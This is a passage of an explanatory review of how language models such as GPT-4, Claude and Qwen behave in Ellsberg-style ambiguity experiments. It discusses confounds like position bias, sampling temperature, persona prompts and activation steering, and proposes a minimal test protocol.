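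| Two balls from the known urn | 1/2 | $1.10 |
| Two balls from the unknown urn | at least 1/2 | $1.01 |

The paper's main result is that 55% preferred a bet with known odds to a bet that was at least as likely to win. But those two bets, in the top and bottom rows, differ in the number of balls as well as in what people know. When both bets used two balls, 45% preferred the known urn. Half of the 17-cent gap in average value between the top and bottom rows is between the two bets with known odds, so unknown odds can't have caused that half. The remaining gap of about nine cents was still statistically significant.

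Misunderstanding of the rules explains little of this. Jabarian and Lazarus offered one group of 179 people two-ball bets on urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100 and 95 to 100 red balls. On average, the group valued the bets at $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08, and 147 people ranked them in the right order, so most understood that an uneven urn is better. Answering these questions did not make them any keener on the unknown urn.

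Maxmin can still explain the preference if a person thinks that someone refills the urn between draws, because the share of red balls can then differ between them. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of a match is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so a maxmin chooser who considers this possible will prefer the known urn. A single prior can't produce the preference in this way. If red has the same average probability μ on two independent draws, the chance of a match is μ² + (1 − μ)², which is again at least 1/2. Jabarian and Lazarus offered 192 people a bet on one ball from each of two separately filled unknown urns. The participants valued it within two cents of the two-ball bet on one unknown urn, so the experiment could not rule out a belief in refilling. The preference therefore counts against a pessimistic single prior, but it counts against maxmin only for people who accept that the mix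 stays the same.

Complexity could also play a part. Jabarian and Lazarus included an urn whose mix came from a known lottery, with every mix equally likely, so the odds could be worked out with an extra step. Jabarian and Lazarus report a strong correlation between avoiding such urns and ordinary ambiguity aversion. Halevy (2007) found that essentially the same people show both, although Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker link.

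### Small mistakes and mixed populations

In Kuzmics and colleagues' 2023 experiment, subjects also made choices that neither a single prior nor a standard ambiguity model allows. Before betting on white, green or yellow, 27 subjects said which bet they would make after each possible result of two practice draws from the unknown urn. The most common plan, chosen by 13 of them, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each.

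A better plan is to bet on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. These two sequences are equally likely whatever the mix, so these bets win half the time on average, compared with 49% for betting on white. In total, 18 of the 27 subjects chose plans that some other plan beats for every mix containing both colours.

However, the better plan raises the overall chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, worth five cents on the $10 prize, so subjects may not have noticed or cared. In a follow-up question, 15 of the 17 who chose white after both mixed results said they would also choose it without practice draws. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as a sign that the same motive drives both choices, and conclude that existing ambiguity models may not correctly explain Ellsberg's pattern either.

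In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) collected richer data by having 154 subjects repeatedly divide a budget among three assets, each paying off in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the others had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. Because prices varied widely, the researchers could test each subject's many choices for consistency without assuming a particular utility function. They scored each subject by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove every inconsistency with a given theory.

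No subject's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 subjects chose as if they were maximising any reasonable utility function. But subjects in an otherwise identical experiment with known probabilities were about as inconsistent with expected utility. So failing to maximise expected utility in an ambiguous task is weak evidence of an attitude to ambiguity unless the same test with known odds gives a better fit.

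Comparing theories person by person was more informative. A version of the alpha-weighted rule fitted better than a single, even probability distribution for 42.9% of subjects, and the single distribution fitted better for 44.8%. The best-fitting α was usually just above 1/2, which indicates mild aversion. An average over such a group would describe few members well. A similar problem could arise if an experimenter pools several language models, or one model's answers to several prompts.

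### Confounds in language models

The most serious problem specific to language models is that they tend to choose an option because of its label or position. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to pick between investment portfolios with stated average returns and risks, answering with a single letter. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio. They scored each model on an index that is 1 if it gives both letters equal probability and 0 if it always gives the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 0.836.

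Buchanan and Foster consider this bias harmless between identical portfolios, since the outcome is the same either way, but it matters in Ellsberg's problem. An even prior makes the two urns equally good, so the bias alone can determine the choice. If a model tends to pick the option listed first and the known bet always comes first, the matching probabilities for red and black might both fall from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives a b of 0.2 without any ambiguity aversion.

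Showing every menu a second time with the labels swapped solves most of this problem. Let Δu be the log-odds of answering A over B when the known bet is A, and Δu′ the log-odds of answering A over B when the known bet is B. The corrected preference for the known bet is

Δz = ½ · (Δu − Δu′).

For example, suppose the bias towards A contributes 5 and a real preference for the known urn contributes 1. Then Δu is 6 and Δu′ is 4, so Δz is 1, which corresponds to choosing the known urn 73% of the time. Averaging the two choice rates instead gives 51%, which hides the preference. With commercial models that only return answers, an experimenter might see A twenty times out of twenty in both versions and be unable to tell whether the model has a preference. In that case, it is better to vary the known chance until the model switches, and to average the switching points from the two versions.

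The number of options can matter too. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the choice between them. Adding it changed the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other in every model, often substantially. Differences in choices between two-bet and three-bet versions of Ellsberg's problem therefore don't necessarily reflect beliefs about the urns.

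Memorised answers are a second concern. Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks, often with both the usual human choices and an explanation of why they break Savage's axioms, and a model may repeat either. Changing the colours, objects and numbers helps. Another test keeps Ellsberg's wording but states the contents of both urns and gives the usually unknown urn better odds. A model that still avoids that urn is probably repeating a familiar answer.

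Experiments also need to control for noise. If a model would choose the known urn half the time, the share of known-urn choices in 20 samples has a standard error of 0.11. Buchanan and Foster sampled the commercial models repeatedly and ran each query in a separate session, which prevents earlier answers from affecting later ones.

Finally, a model receives no money. Jabarian and Lazarus paid participants according to randomly selected answers, so a careless answer could reduce their pay. A model told that it can win $100 may answer as a person would, as an adviser would, or as the wording suggests. Experimenters can at least vary the stated prize. Under subjective expected utility or maxmin, the matching probability does not depend on the size of the prize, so if a model's matching probability changes with the prize, neither theory explains the change.

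### Why choice rates do not reveal beliefs

Even without these biases, the share of times a model picks an option says little about its beliefs. Helzner assumes that a chooser picks option r with a probability proportional to exp(k · EU(r)), where EU(r) is the option's expected utility and k is the chooser's sensitivity to expected utility. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and as k grows she almost always picks the best option. The log-odds between two options are then

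k · (EU(r) − EU(s)).

Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose there are three prizes with utilities 0, v and 1. One chooser has v = 0.4 and gives an option a 0.5 chance of the middle prize and a 0.3 chance of the best prize. Another has v = 0.8 and gives the option a 0.25 chance of the middle prize and a 0.3 chance of the best. Both value the option at 0.5.

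With many different options, the trade-off is no longer exact, and enough data could in principle separate beliefs from utilities. Helzner tested how well this works by simulating 50 choosers with known parameters and estimating those parameters from their choices. The estimates of k were good, and the 90% intervals for k contained the true value for 45 of the 50 choosers, but the intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide.

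He then added choices between lotteries with stated odds. These choices depend on utilities but not on beliefs, and Helzner proves that a varied enough set of lotteries identifies the utilities. But replacing some of the uncertain choices with lottery choices narrowed the intervals for utilities by less than 1%. Even when a quantity can be recovered in theory, doing so can take far more data than a typical experiment collects.

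Ellsberg's bets avoid part of the problem because they have only two outcomes. Helzner sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves no utility to estimate. The sensitivity k can still be confused with beliefs. If a model chooses the known 50–50 urn 73% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are about 1. The model may give red from the unknown urn a probability of 0.4 with k = 10, or 0.3 with k = 5. Varying the known chance separates these cases, because under this rule the model is indifferent when the known chance equals its own probability, whatever k is. This matching probability is therefore more informative than a choice rate.

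Helzner also explains that replacing expected utility with maxmin in his statistical model isn't straightforward, because the minimum over a set of priors has kinks that his estimation method can't handle. Smoothing them adds another parameter, which could be hard to distinguish from k in the data. Tests that rule out whole classes of explanation, such as the two-ball bet, don't need this kind of model.

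### A minimal test

A test of a language model needs at least the following steps, each run in separate sessions, with the options in both orders, several wordings and enough samples to estimate the noise.

1. Offer two bets with known chances, such as 45% and 55%, and then two identical bets. A model that doesn't reliably take the better known bet can't give interpretable answers about unknown ones.
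2. Measure matching probabilities for three colours and for each pair of colours, and compute a and b. Repeat this with the mix stated, since any b that remains is not a response to ambiguity.
3. State that someone sealed the urn before the model names a colour, and let the model choose between its own colour from that urn and a known 49% chance.
4. Repeat step 3 with an urn whose mix came from a known lottery. If the model avoids this urn just as often, complexity may explain its choices.
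5. Offer the two-ball bet on a sealed urn, state that the mix stays the same between draws, and make the known 50–50 urn pay slightly less. Check separately that the model prefers a known 60–40 urn to a known 50–50 urn in this game.

The lower payment in step 5 breaks the tie that maxmin would otherwise allow. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the system passes the controls in steps 1 and 4.

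| Explanation | b before the urn is sealed | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic single prior | 0 | unknown urn | unknown urn |
| Single prior with suspicion of rigging | positive | unknown urn | unknown urn |
| Maxmin with a wide set | positive | known bet | unknown urn |
| Avoiding whatever the prompt calls unknown | positive | known bet | known urn |

An AI system that takes the known bet in step 3 and the unknown urn in step 5 behaves as maxmin predicts. The smooth ambiguity model can also predict these choices, so they do not establish that the system has a credal set.

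## Language models given Ellsberg's choices

Researchers have given language models both of Ellsberg's problems and new gambles on urns with partly unknown contents. In the two versions closest to Ellsberg's own, GPT-4 and three other large models from 2023 and 2024 consistently chose the known odds. Neither version includes every step of the minimal test, but each rules out some explanations.

### GPT-4 and the three-colour urn

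Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave the three-colour problem to a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) at temperature 0. They swapped the roles of black and yellow, so black pays the same under both bets in each pair. The table shows the two choices, with Weber and Tan's (2012) figures for people.

| Bet with known odds | Bet with unknown odds | People choosing the known odds | GPT-4's choice |
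|---|---|---|---|
| red (1/3) | yellow (0 to 2/3) | 59.8% | known |
| yellow or black (2/3) | red or black (1/3 to 1) | 71.5% | known |

Each of GPT-4's two choices matches that of most people. The figures for people do not show how many made both choices, but if everyone answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Nobandegani and colleagues do not say how many times they ran GPT-4, but they report that it made each choice more often than chance in a binomial test at the 1% level, which requires at least seven runs even if all of them agree. The answers varied somewhat between runs even though the temperature was zero.

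GPT-4 explained its first choice by writing that the chance of yellow could be as low as 0, while red guaranteed 1/3, which is the comparison that maxmin expected utility makes. For the second choice, it wrote that "yellow or black" had a higher chance of winning because it always has 60 winning balls, whereas "red or black" could have a lower chance if there were any yellow balls. Nobandegani and colleagues point out that both claims are wrong. "Red or black" wins on every ball that isn't yellow, so it is the better bet whenever there are fewer than 30 yellow balls. The correct worst-case argument would have been that "red or black" might have only 30 winning balls, while "yellow or black" always has 60.

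Because of these errors, Nobandegani and colleagues caution against reading the choices as ambiguity aversion. However, in both published answers GPT-4 named its choice in the first sentence and gave its reasons afterwards. A language model generates text in order, so those reasons can't have influenced the choice. They are therefore weak evidence of what produced it, whether or not they are sound.

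Nobandegani and colleagues also tested choices with stated odds as a control. In one problem, two gambles share a 66% chance of the same prize z. Gamble A adds a 33% chance of $2,500, and gamble B adds a 34% chance of $2,400. The shared chance of z should not affect the choice, just as yellow should not in Ellsberg's bets. But in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 data, 83% of people chose A when z was $0 and only 18% did when z was $2,400. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox. GPT-4 chose A both times after calculating the average winnings, which were $825 for A and $816 for B when z was $0, and $2,409 for A and $2,400 for B when z was $2,400. It was also consistent in a variant that scaled down the chances of winning.

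GPT-4 therefore ignored a shared component when it knew the odds but not when some of them were unknown. This is better evidence than a failure in the ambiguous task alone, because people in Dembo and colleagues' experiment were about as inconsistent with known odds as with unknown ones. But the difference may simply reflect whether GPT-4 had the numbers to calculate expected winnings. In the control problems, it multiplied prizes by stated chances before it chose. With the urn, it would first have had to estimate the number of yellow balls, and neither published answer contains an estimate. With an estimate of 30, the two bets in each pair would have had equal expected value.

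### Adding a principle to the prompt

Nobandegani and colleagues then added to the prompt what they call the invariance principle, under which a chooser can remove any event common to both options before comparing them. This is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle. GPT-4 now chose red from the first pair and "red or black", which has unknown odds, from the second. Some of its explanations were still faulty.

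The new choices fit a single prior that expects fewer than 30 yellow balls, but GPT-4 didn't state that belief in its published explanation for the second choice. It removed black from both options, which left red against yellow, and preferred red because there were certain to be 30 red balls and there might be fewer yellow ones. This is still mostly worst-case reasoning, applied after removing the color that both options shared.

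| Stage at which the chooser compares worst cases | Lowest chance, option with red | Lowest chance, option with yellow | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| before removing black | 1/3 | 2/3 | yellow or black |
| after removing black | 1/3 | 0 | red or black |

So a chooser can hold the full credal set, compare worst cases, and still obey Savage's axiom in this problem if someone tells her to simplify first. Nobandegani and colleagues conclude that the principle made GPT-4's decisions more rational. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply a rule from its prompt and that the rule changed its choice, but not that GPT-4 came to hold a single probability for yellow.

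### Two urns and four families of models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used Ellsberg's two-urn problem as one of 16 questions from the psychology of judgment and choice. They tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024, with a large, a smaller and an older model from each of four families. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. In the Claude family, the smaller model was Claude 3 Haiku and the older one was Claude 2.

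In the ambiguity question, Urn C has a known 50–50 mix of red and black, while Urn U has an unknown mix. The model first chooses between R1, which pays $20 for drawing red from Urn C, and R2, which pays $20 for drawing red from Urn U. It then chooses between B1 and B2, which pay $20 for drawing black from Urn C and Urn U, respectively. For each choice, the model also gives its confidence, a short explanation and whether its reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. Bini and colleagues asked both questions in a single prompt, which they ran 100 times per model at a temperature of 0.5.

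They classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational by their standard and matched people's usual choice in earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of human-like answers on the six questions about preferences.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats equal final amounts differently when they are described as gains or losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
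| Refuses an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Overweights small chances | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Will travel to save $5 on a cheap item but not on an expensive one | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prefers the known urn for both colours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Is impatient about today but not about next month | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

The ambiguity question is the only one on which all four large models gave the human-like answer every time. General caution doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B also accepted a 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 every time. A pessimistic single prior doesn't explain it either, because the models chose the known urn whichever colour they were betting on.

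An even prior allows choosing Urn C both times, because it makes the urns equally good in each choice. Bini and colleagues classify this pattern as irrational, which is correct only if the preference for Urn C is strict. Ellsberg tested for strict preference by removing a winning ball from the known urn, a check that Bini and colleagues did not run.

The order of the options could easily break a tie in favour of the known urn. Urn C came first in the description, and its bets were listed first and labelled R1 and B1. Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios showed how strong such effects can be. Because both questions are in a single prompt, the model has already written "R1" when it reaches the second and may repeat the pattern. The model must also give its choice before its explanation, so the explanation can't correct for these effects.

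Unanimity over 100 runs also does not imply a strong preference. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds between two possible answers, so an answer with an underlying probability of 75% rises to 90%. Bini and colleagues also sampled only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%. If the program applies the temperature first, as is usual, any answer with an underlying probability above 75% will be chosen every time. The 100 runs therefore measure how much sampling changes the answer to one fixed prompt, not how 100 different participants would choose.

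*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested chose an urn with a known 50–50 mix nearly every time. But the prize was only for drawing red, so a single prior that was pessimistic about red in the other urn could explain that result.

### Model size and instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues' main finding about preferences is that newer and larger models answer more like people. For example, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one. The table shows the estimated differences across all four model families, in percentage points.

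| Comparison | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older models | −23 | +27 |
| Large models against smaller models of the same generation | −33 | +22 (not significant) |

These figures pool the six questions, so they do not show whether model size or age affects answers to the ambiguity question. With only six questions, one or two can also strongly affect an average. The comparison by size is also uncertain because companies do not publish the sizes of most of the commercial models. Bini and colleagues rely on unofficial estimates and count GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. They conjecture that training on human feedback may be partly responsible for the human-like answers.

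Their ten questions about beliefs gave the opposite result, with larger and newer models more often correct. This contrast depends on classifying the ambiguity question as one about preferences. Ellsberg's choices involve both beliefs and preferences, so two models with identical attitudes to ambiguity could answer this question differently because one has a wider set of probabilities.

Bini and colleagues also added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, an improvement that Bini and colleagues call economically modest. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points.

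An average of 4.3 points over six questions could mean that every question moved by about four points, or that one moved by 26 and the others not at all, so it doesn't show whether the instruction affected choices between the urns. The ambiguity question is also a poor test of such an instruction. A model that obeyed it perfectly and had an even prior could still choose Urn C for both colours, which Bini and colleagues would count as irrational.

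Longer instructions did no better. Bini and colleagues tried a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which had no significant effect, and a summary of known human biases with a warning to avoid them, which reduced rational answers by 29 points. They tested both only on three questions about choices with known odds, so the results don't show whether a worked procedure would change a model's choice between urns. To apply the procedure to Ellsberg's bets, a model would first need a probability for red from Urn U, and if it used 0.5, the bets would have equal expected utility.

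### Explanations that fit the choices

In the three-colour problem, the known bet was option A in the first pair and option B in the second, so a model that always picked the first option, or the letter A, would not have made GPT-4's choices. In the two-urn problem, the known bet was always first, so that experiment does not rule out a bias toward the first option.

| Explanation | GPT-4, three colours | Four large models, two urns |
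|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic single prior | ruled out | ruled out |
| Even prior, with ties going to the first option | ruled out | possible |
| Single prior with suspicion of rigging | possible | possible |
| Maxmin with a wide set | possible | possible |
| Avoiding whatever the prompt describes as unknown | possible | possible |
| Repeating a familiar answer | possible | possible |

Suspicion that the urn was rigged could still explain the choices, because neither group told the models that the urn had been sealed before the bet. In the three-colour problem, a suspicious chooser would expect few yellow balls when betting on yellow and many when betting on "red or black", so she would take the known odds both times.

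The models may well have been familiar with both problems, which stay close to Ellsberg's text. Changing the prize to $20 or swapping two colours does little to disguise the original. Nobandegani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data may have included their examples, and recommend testing models on new, unpublished versions. Both experiments also used only bets that offered a prize, so neither tested whether the models would avoid unknown odds of losing money.

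### Thirty gambles in three tiers

Helzner wrote 30 gambles instead of copying Ellsberg's bets. Each uses an urn of 60 to 120 balls and pays $0, $1, $2 or $3 depending on the colour drawn. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), a companion report on the GPT-4o part of the experiment, describes three tiers.

- In eight gambles, the model knows the exact number of balls of each colour.
- In twelve, it has only limits for some colours, such as "at least" or "at most" a certain number, along with the total.
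- In ten, it knows the count for one colour, and the rest of the urn is an unknown mixture. These are closest to Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures each, in the following steps.

1. The model writes a short assessment of each gamble, covering its payoff chances and any ambiguity.
2. It then picks one gamble from a menu of two to four, using those assessments.
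3. It answers 100 such menus three times each, with the gambles in a different order each time, which gives 300 choices per temperature. Helzner shuffled the order because his preliminary runs had shown a position bias.
4. A program converts each assessment into 32 numbers that summarise its text. From these numbers and the choices, a statistical model estimates the chooser's beliefs, its utilities and k, its sensitivity to expected utility.

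The table shows the median estimates of k. The two companies allow different ranges of temperature, so the settings differ.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, k | 110 | 107 | 100 | 84 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, temperature | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, k | 85 | 56 | 82 | 53 | 66 |

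If two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.01 (three cents if utility is proportional to money), a chooser with k = 110 takes the better one 75% of the time, and a chooser with k = 52 takes it 63% of the time. GPT-4o's choices therefore followed its estimated expected utilities less closely at high temperatures. The probability that k falls as temperature rises was 98% for GPT-4o. Most of the fall came at the top of the temperature range, and the estimates of k at 0.0 and 0.3 were practically indistinguishable.

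For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the probability of a fall was only 77%, and Helzner treats the result as inconclusive. The difference between the models also appeared in a parallel experiment on insurance claims, and the companion report took it as confirmation that the model matters more than the task. Helzner's later paper calls the pattern only suggestive. For the insurance experiment, he calculated that he could reliably detect a trend in Claude's results only if it was steeper than the one he had found in GPT-4o.

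### Why the fitted model cannot detect ambiguity aversion

Helzner says that the experiment does not test for ambiguity aversion. The reason is that his statistical model estimates a separate set of probabilities for each gamble. Since there are 32 numbers per assessment and only 30 gambles, the model can assign almost any beliefs to any gamble. The beliefs it assigns to two gambles on the same urn need not agree.

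Suppose a maxmin chooser faced Ellsberg's four original bets in this experiment. No single prior can produce her values, since she gives black no chance and its opposite, "red or yellow", a chance of only 1/3. But Helzner's model could give each bet its own pessimistic belief and match all four values almost exactly. The fitted k would be high, so the pattern that Ellsberg used to refute subjective expected utility would look like close conformity to it.

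Ambiguity aversion could appear in the estimates as pessimistic beliefs or, if beliefs couldn't account for it, as random error, which would lower the estimate of k. Helzner concludes that his approach can't separate an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise. He suggests using models with an explicit parameter for ambiguity attitude, such as the alpha-weighted rule, and estimating k separately for each of the three tiers.

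The estimates also reflect both the model's assessments of the gambles and its choices between them. A higher temperature makes both the assessments and the choices more random, so the fall in GPT-4o's k could come from either. Because the choosing model works from its own assessments, an assessment that calls a gamble risky or unclear could make that gamble less appealing before the model compares the odds.

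The eight gambles with known contents could provide a control that the fitted model doesn't use. A researcher can calculate their average winnings from the ball counts and check whether the language model picks the best gamble. She could then offer the same gambles with some counts hidden and measure how much less the language model values each one. To rule out a single pessimistic prior as the explanation, she would need pairs of gambles that pay out on opposite colours from the same urn.

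## How reasoning, post-training and personas change the choices

The models tested on Ellsberg's problems chose before explaining their choices, and they were not given a persona. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Post-training shapes how cautious a model is by default, and a prompt can ask it to act like a frightened or an adventurous person. If reasoning, post-training or a persona changes a model's choice between urns, that may help explain the original choice.

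Most experiments of this kind offer gambles with stated odds, so they measure attitudes to risk, which are a poor guide to attitudes to ambiguity. Suppose a model values money by the square root of the amount, so that an even chance of $100 is worth only $25 to it. It is strongly risk-averse, but with an even prior it is still indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns because both pay the same prize. Conversely, two of the models that avoided the unknown urn in Bini and colleagues' tests always accepted a risky even bet.

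### Reasoning and the unknown urn

*Sparks of Rationality* is useful because it tested attitudes to both risk and ambiguity on the same open models. These included two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, and Olmo-3-7B, which has a reasoning version and a conversational version.

The risk questions asked the models to choose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated chance of winning. The gamble's average winnings were 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely depended on which option was worth more. With reasoning, the models switched sharply to the gamble once its average winnings passed the sure amount.

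In the ambiguity questions, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. The prize for drawing red was the same for both urns but varied between questions, and the two options appeared in random order. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Qwen3-8B was an exception, choosing erratically and giving different results with reasoning on and off.

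These two results are compatible. With a $30 prize and an even prior, each urn is worth $15 on average, so a model that calculates expected winnings finds a tie. Something else has to break the tie, and random ordering rules out a simple preference for the first option. The model may dislike ambiguity or avoid anything that the prompt calls "unknown".

A slightly pessimistic single prior would also break the tie, and reasoning could strengthen its effect. Suppose a model gives red from the unknown urn a probability of 0.45, which makes the known urn worth $1.50 more. If each extra dollar adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the known urn, the model chooses it 68% of the time, and if each adds 4, more than 99% of the time. A model that responds more sharply to value therefore looks more averse to ambiguity, even with the same belief.

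The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B at first seemed indifferent to ambiguity, but it was largely following the order of the options. A 50% rate of choosing the known urn can come from real indifference, random answers or a position habit. A control with two known urns, one better than the other, would detect random answers and position habits.

*Sparks of Rationality* also checked whether models obey four axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity, which requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Reasoning models obeyed the axioms more often. This isn't evidence against ambiguity aversion, because the gambles all had stated odds. Every distribution in a credal set assigns those same odds, so the lowest expected utility over the set equals the ordinary expected utility. A model that follows maxmin could therefore get a perfect score and still show Ellsberg's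 pattern. For two of the axioms, the prompt also told the model to maximise its money, so those scores partly measure arithmetic and instruction-following.

### Sadness in the prompt and sadness in the activations

Psychological research suggests that sad people avoid ambiguity less than others do. *Sparks of Rationality* tested whether language models do the same, using two methods to induce sadness in them.

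- Prompting: the instructions ask the model to pretend to be a person who feels sad, with wording that sets the strength of the feeling.
- Injection: the researchers compare the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on emotional and neutral texts. This gives them a direction v that represents sadness. They then add it to the activations h at chosen layers while the model writes:

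h′ = h + β · v/‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and β sets the strength.

The sad prompt made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn slightly more often, and the share of known-urn choices stayed near 100% when the wording was toned down. Injecting sadness instead made the model choose the known urn less often, particularly when the prize was large, and a higher β strengthened the effect. Injection had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B.

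Injection therefore reproduced the human pattern, but a model that is losing track of the question would also drift towards 50%. In the risk questions, a high enough β made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to differences in value. One published transcript shows Qwen3-8B, under a strong injection of fear, repeatedly asking what the question is. But Qwen3-4B's choices between urns still varied with the size of the prize, which suggests it was reading the numbers. The rise under the sad prompt is also hard to interpret, because the share was already too high to grow much. And since only red paid, either kind of sadness might have changed the model's estimate of its luck instead of its attitude to unknown odds.

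Fear had clearer effects on choices with stated odds. Even mildly worded fear in the prompt almost stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling, whatever the gamble was worth. Injected fear worked more gradually, lowering the exponent in the model's utility for money from about 0.95 to about 0.8. If nothing else changed, the model would value an even chance of $100 the same as a sure $42, down from $48.

### Personalities and stories

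*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) used prompts to raise or lower GPT-4o's scores on five standard personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, and then asked what guaranteed amount the model valued as much as each gamble. With no personality prompt, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. The prompts made it risk-averse or risk-seeking, and openness had the largest effect, as it does in studies of people.

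An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, followed the human pattern less consistently. Its willingness to take risks changed steadily when the prompt varied the strength of one trait word, but not when the prompt moved from a trait word to its opposite. Personality prompts also disrupted an earlier measurement method, in which the model accepted or rejected each sure amount in a list, because the model often accepted all of them or rejected all of them.

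A simple explanation for the match with human data is that many published studies report that open people take more risks, and a model can learn this from text and apply it to the character in the prompt. The model does not need to rely on such findings to have an attitude of its own.

The story around a gamble can affect a model's choices as much as a personality does. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, asked five models to choose among three options with equal average payoffs: one certain, one moderately risky and one very risky. Each scenario had two versions, one about gaining something and the other about avoiding a loss. The table shows how often the models, taken together, chose the certain option.

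| Scenario | Version about gains | Version about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when facing losses. The first two scenarios fit this prediction, but the merger shows almost no effect and the career change shows the opposite. Reasoning made little difference. In the championship scenario, the effect on a two-point scale was 1.64 for OpenAI's o3, 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4 without it. Models that calculated the average payoffs were about as susceptible as those that did not. But when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as purely mathematical problems, the effect disappeared.

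These options had equal expected value, as the two urns do under an even prior, so calculation left the choice open and the wording could decide it. But the wording sometimes also changed what a sensible person would want. In the gains version of the championship scenario, the score is level with two minutes left, and the certain option gives a small lead. In the losses version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in the first case and gamble in the second. Some of the effect may therefore reflect goals that the models inferred from the story.

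Whether it's bad for attitudes to be so adjustable depends on the use. An assistant that invests for a cautious client should adopt the client's attitude. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, consider it worth measuring how easily a model's risk aversion can be changed, and argue that developers need to be able to audit and adjust that aversion.

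### Training for reasoning and training for conversation

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. They used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version, and varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. One pair offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, which are worth $33 and $32.64 on average.

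The models formed two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for commercial conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational models, so reasoning models should be easier to test with urns.

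Comparing pairs of open models helps to identify the cause. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably a model takes the option it values more. They let it range from 0.01, where choices are close to coin tosses, to 1,000, where they are practically deterministic. The table shows the estimates for gambles with stated odds.

| Family | Conversational version: gains | Conversational version: losses | Reasoning version: gains | Reasoning version: losses |
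|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. They also examined Olmo after each of its three post-training stages, which are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. With stated odds, the reasoning version of the 7B model was already highly decisive after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed little, so they suggest that the reasoning and conversational versions diverge during that first stage. They add that the conversational version started from the reasoning version's fine-tuned weights. If so, further training for conversation may have removed some of that decisiveness.

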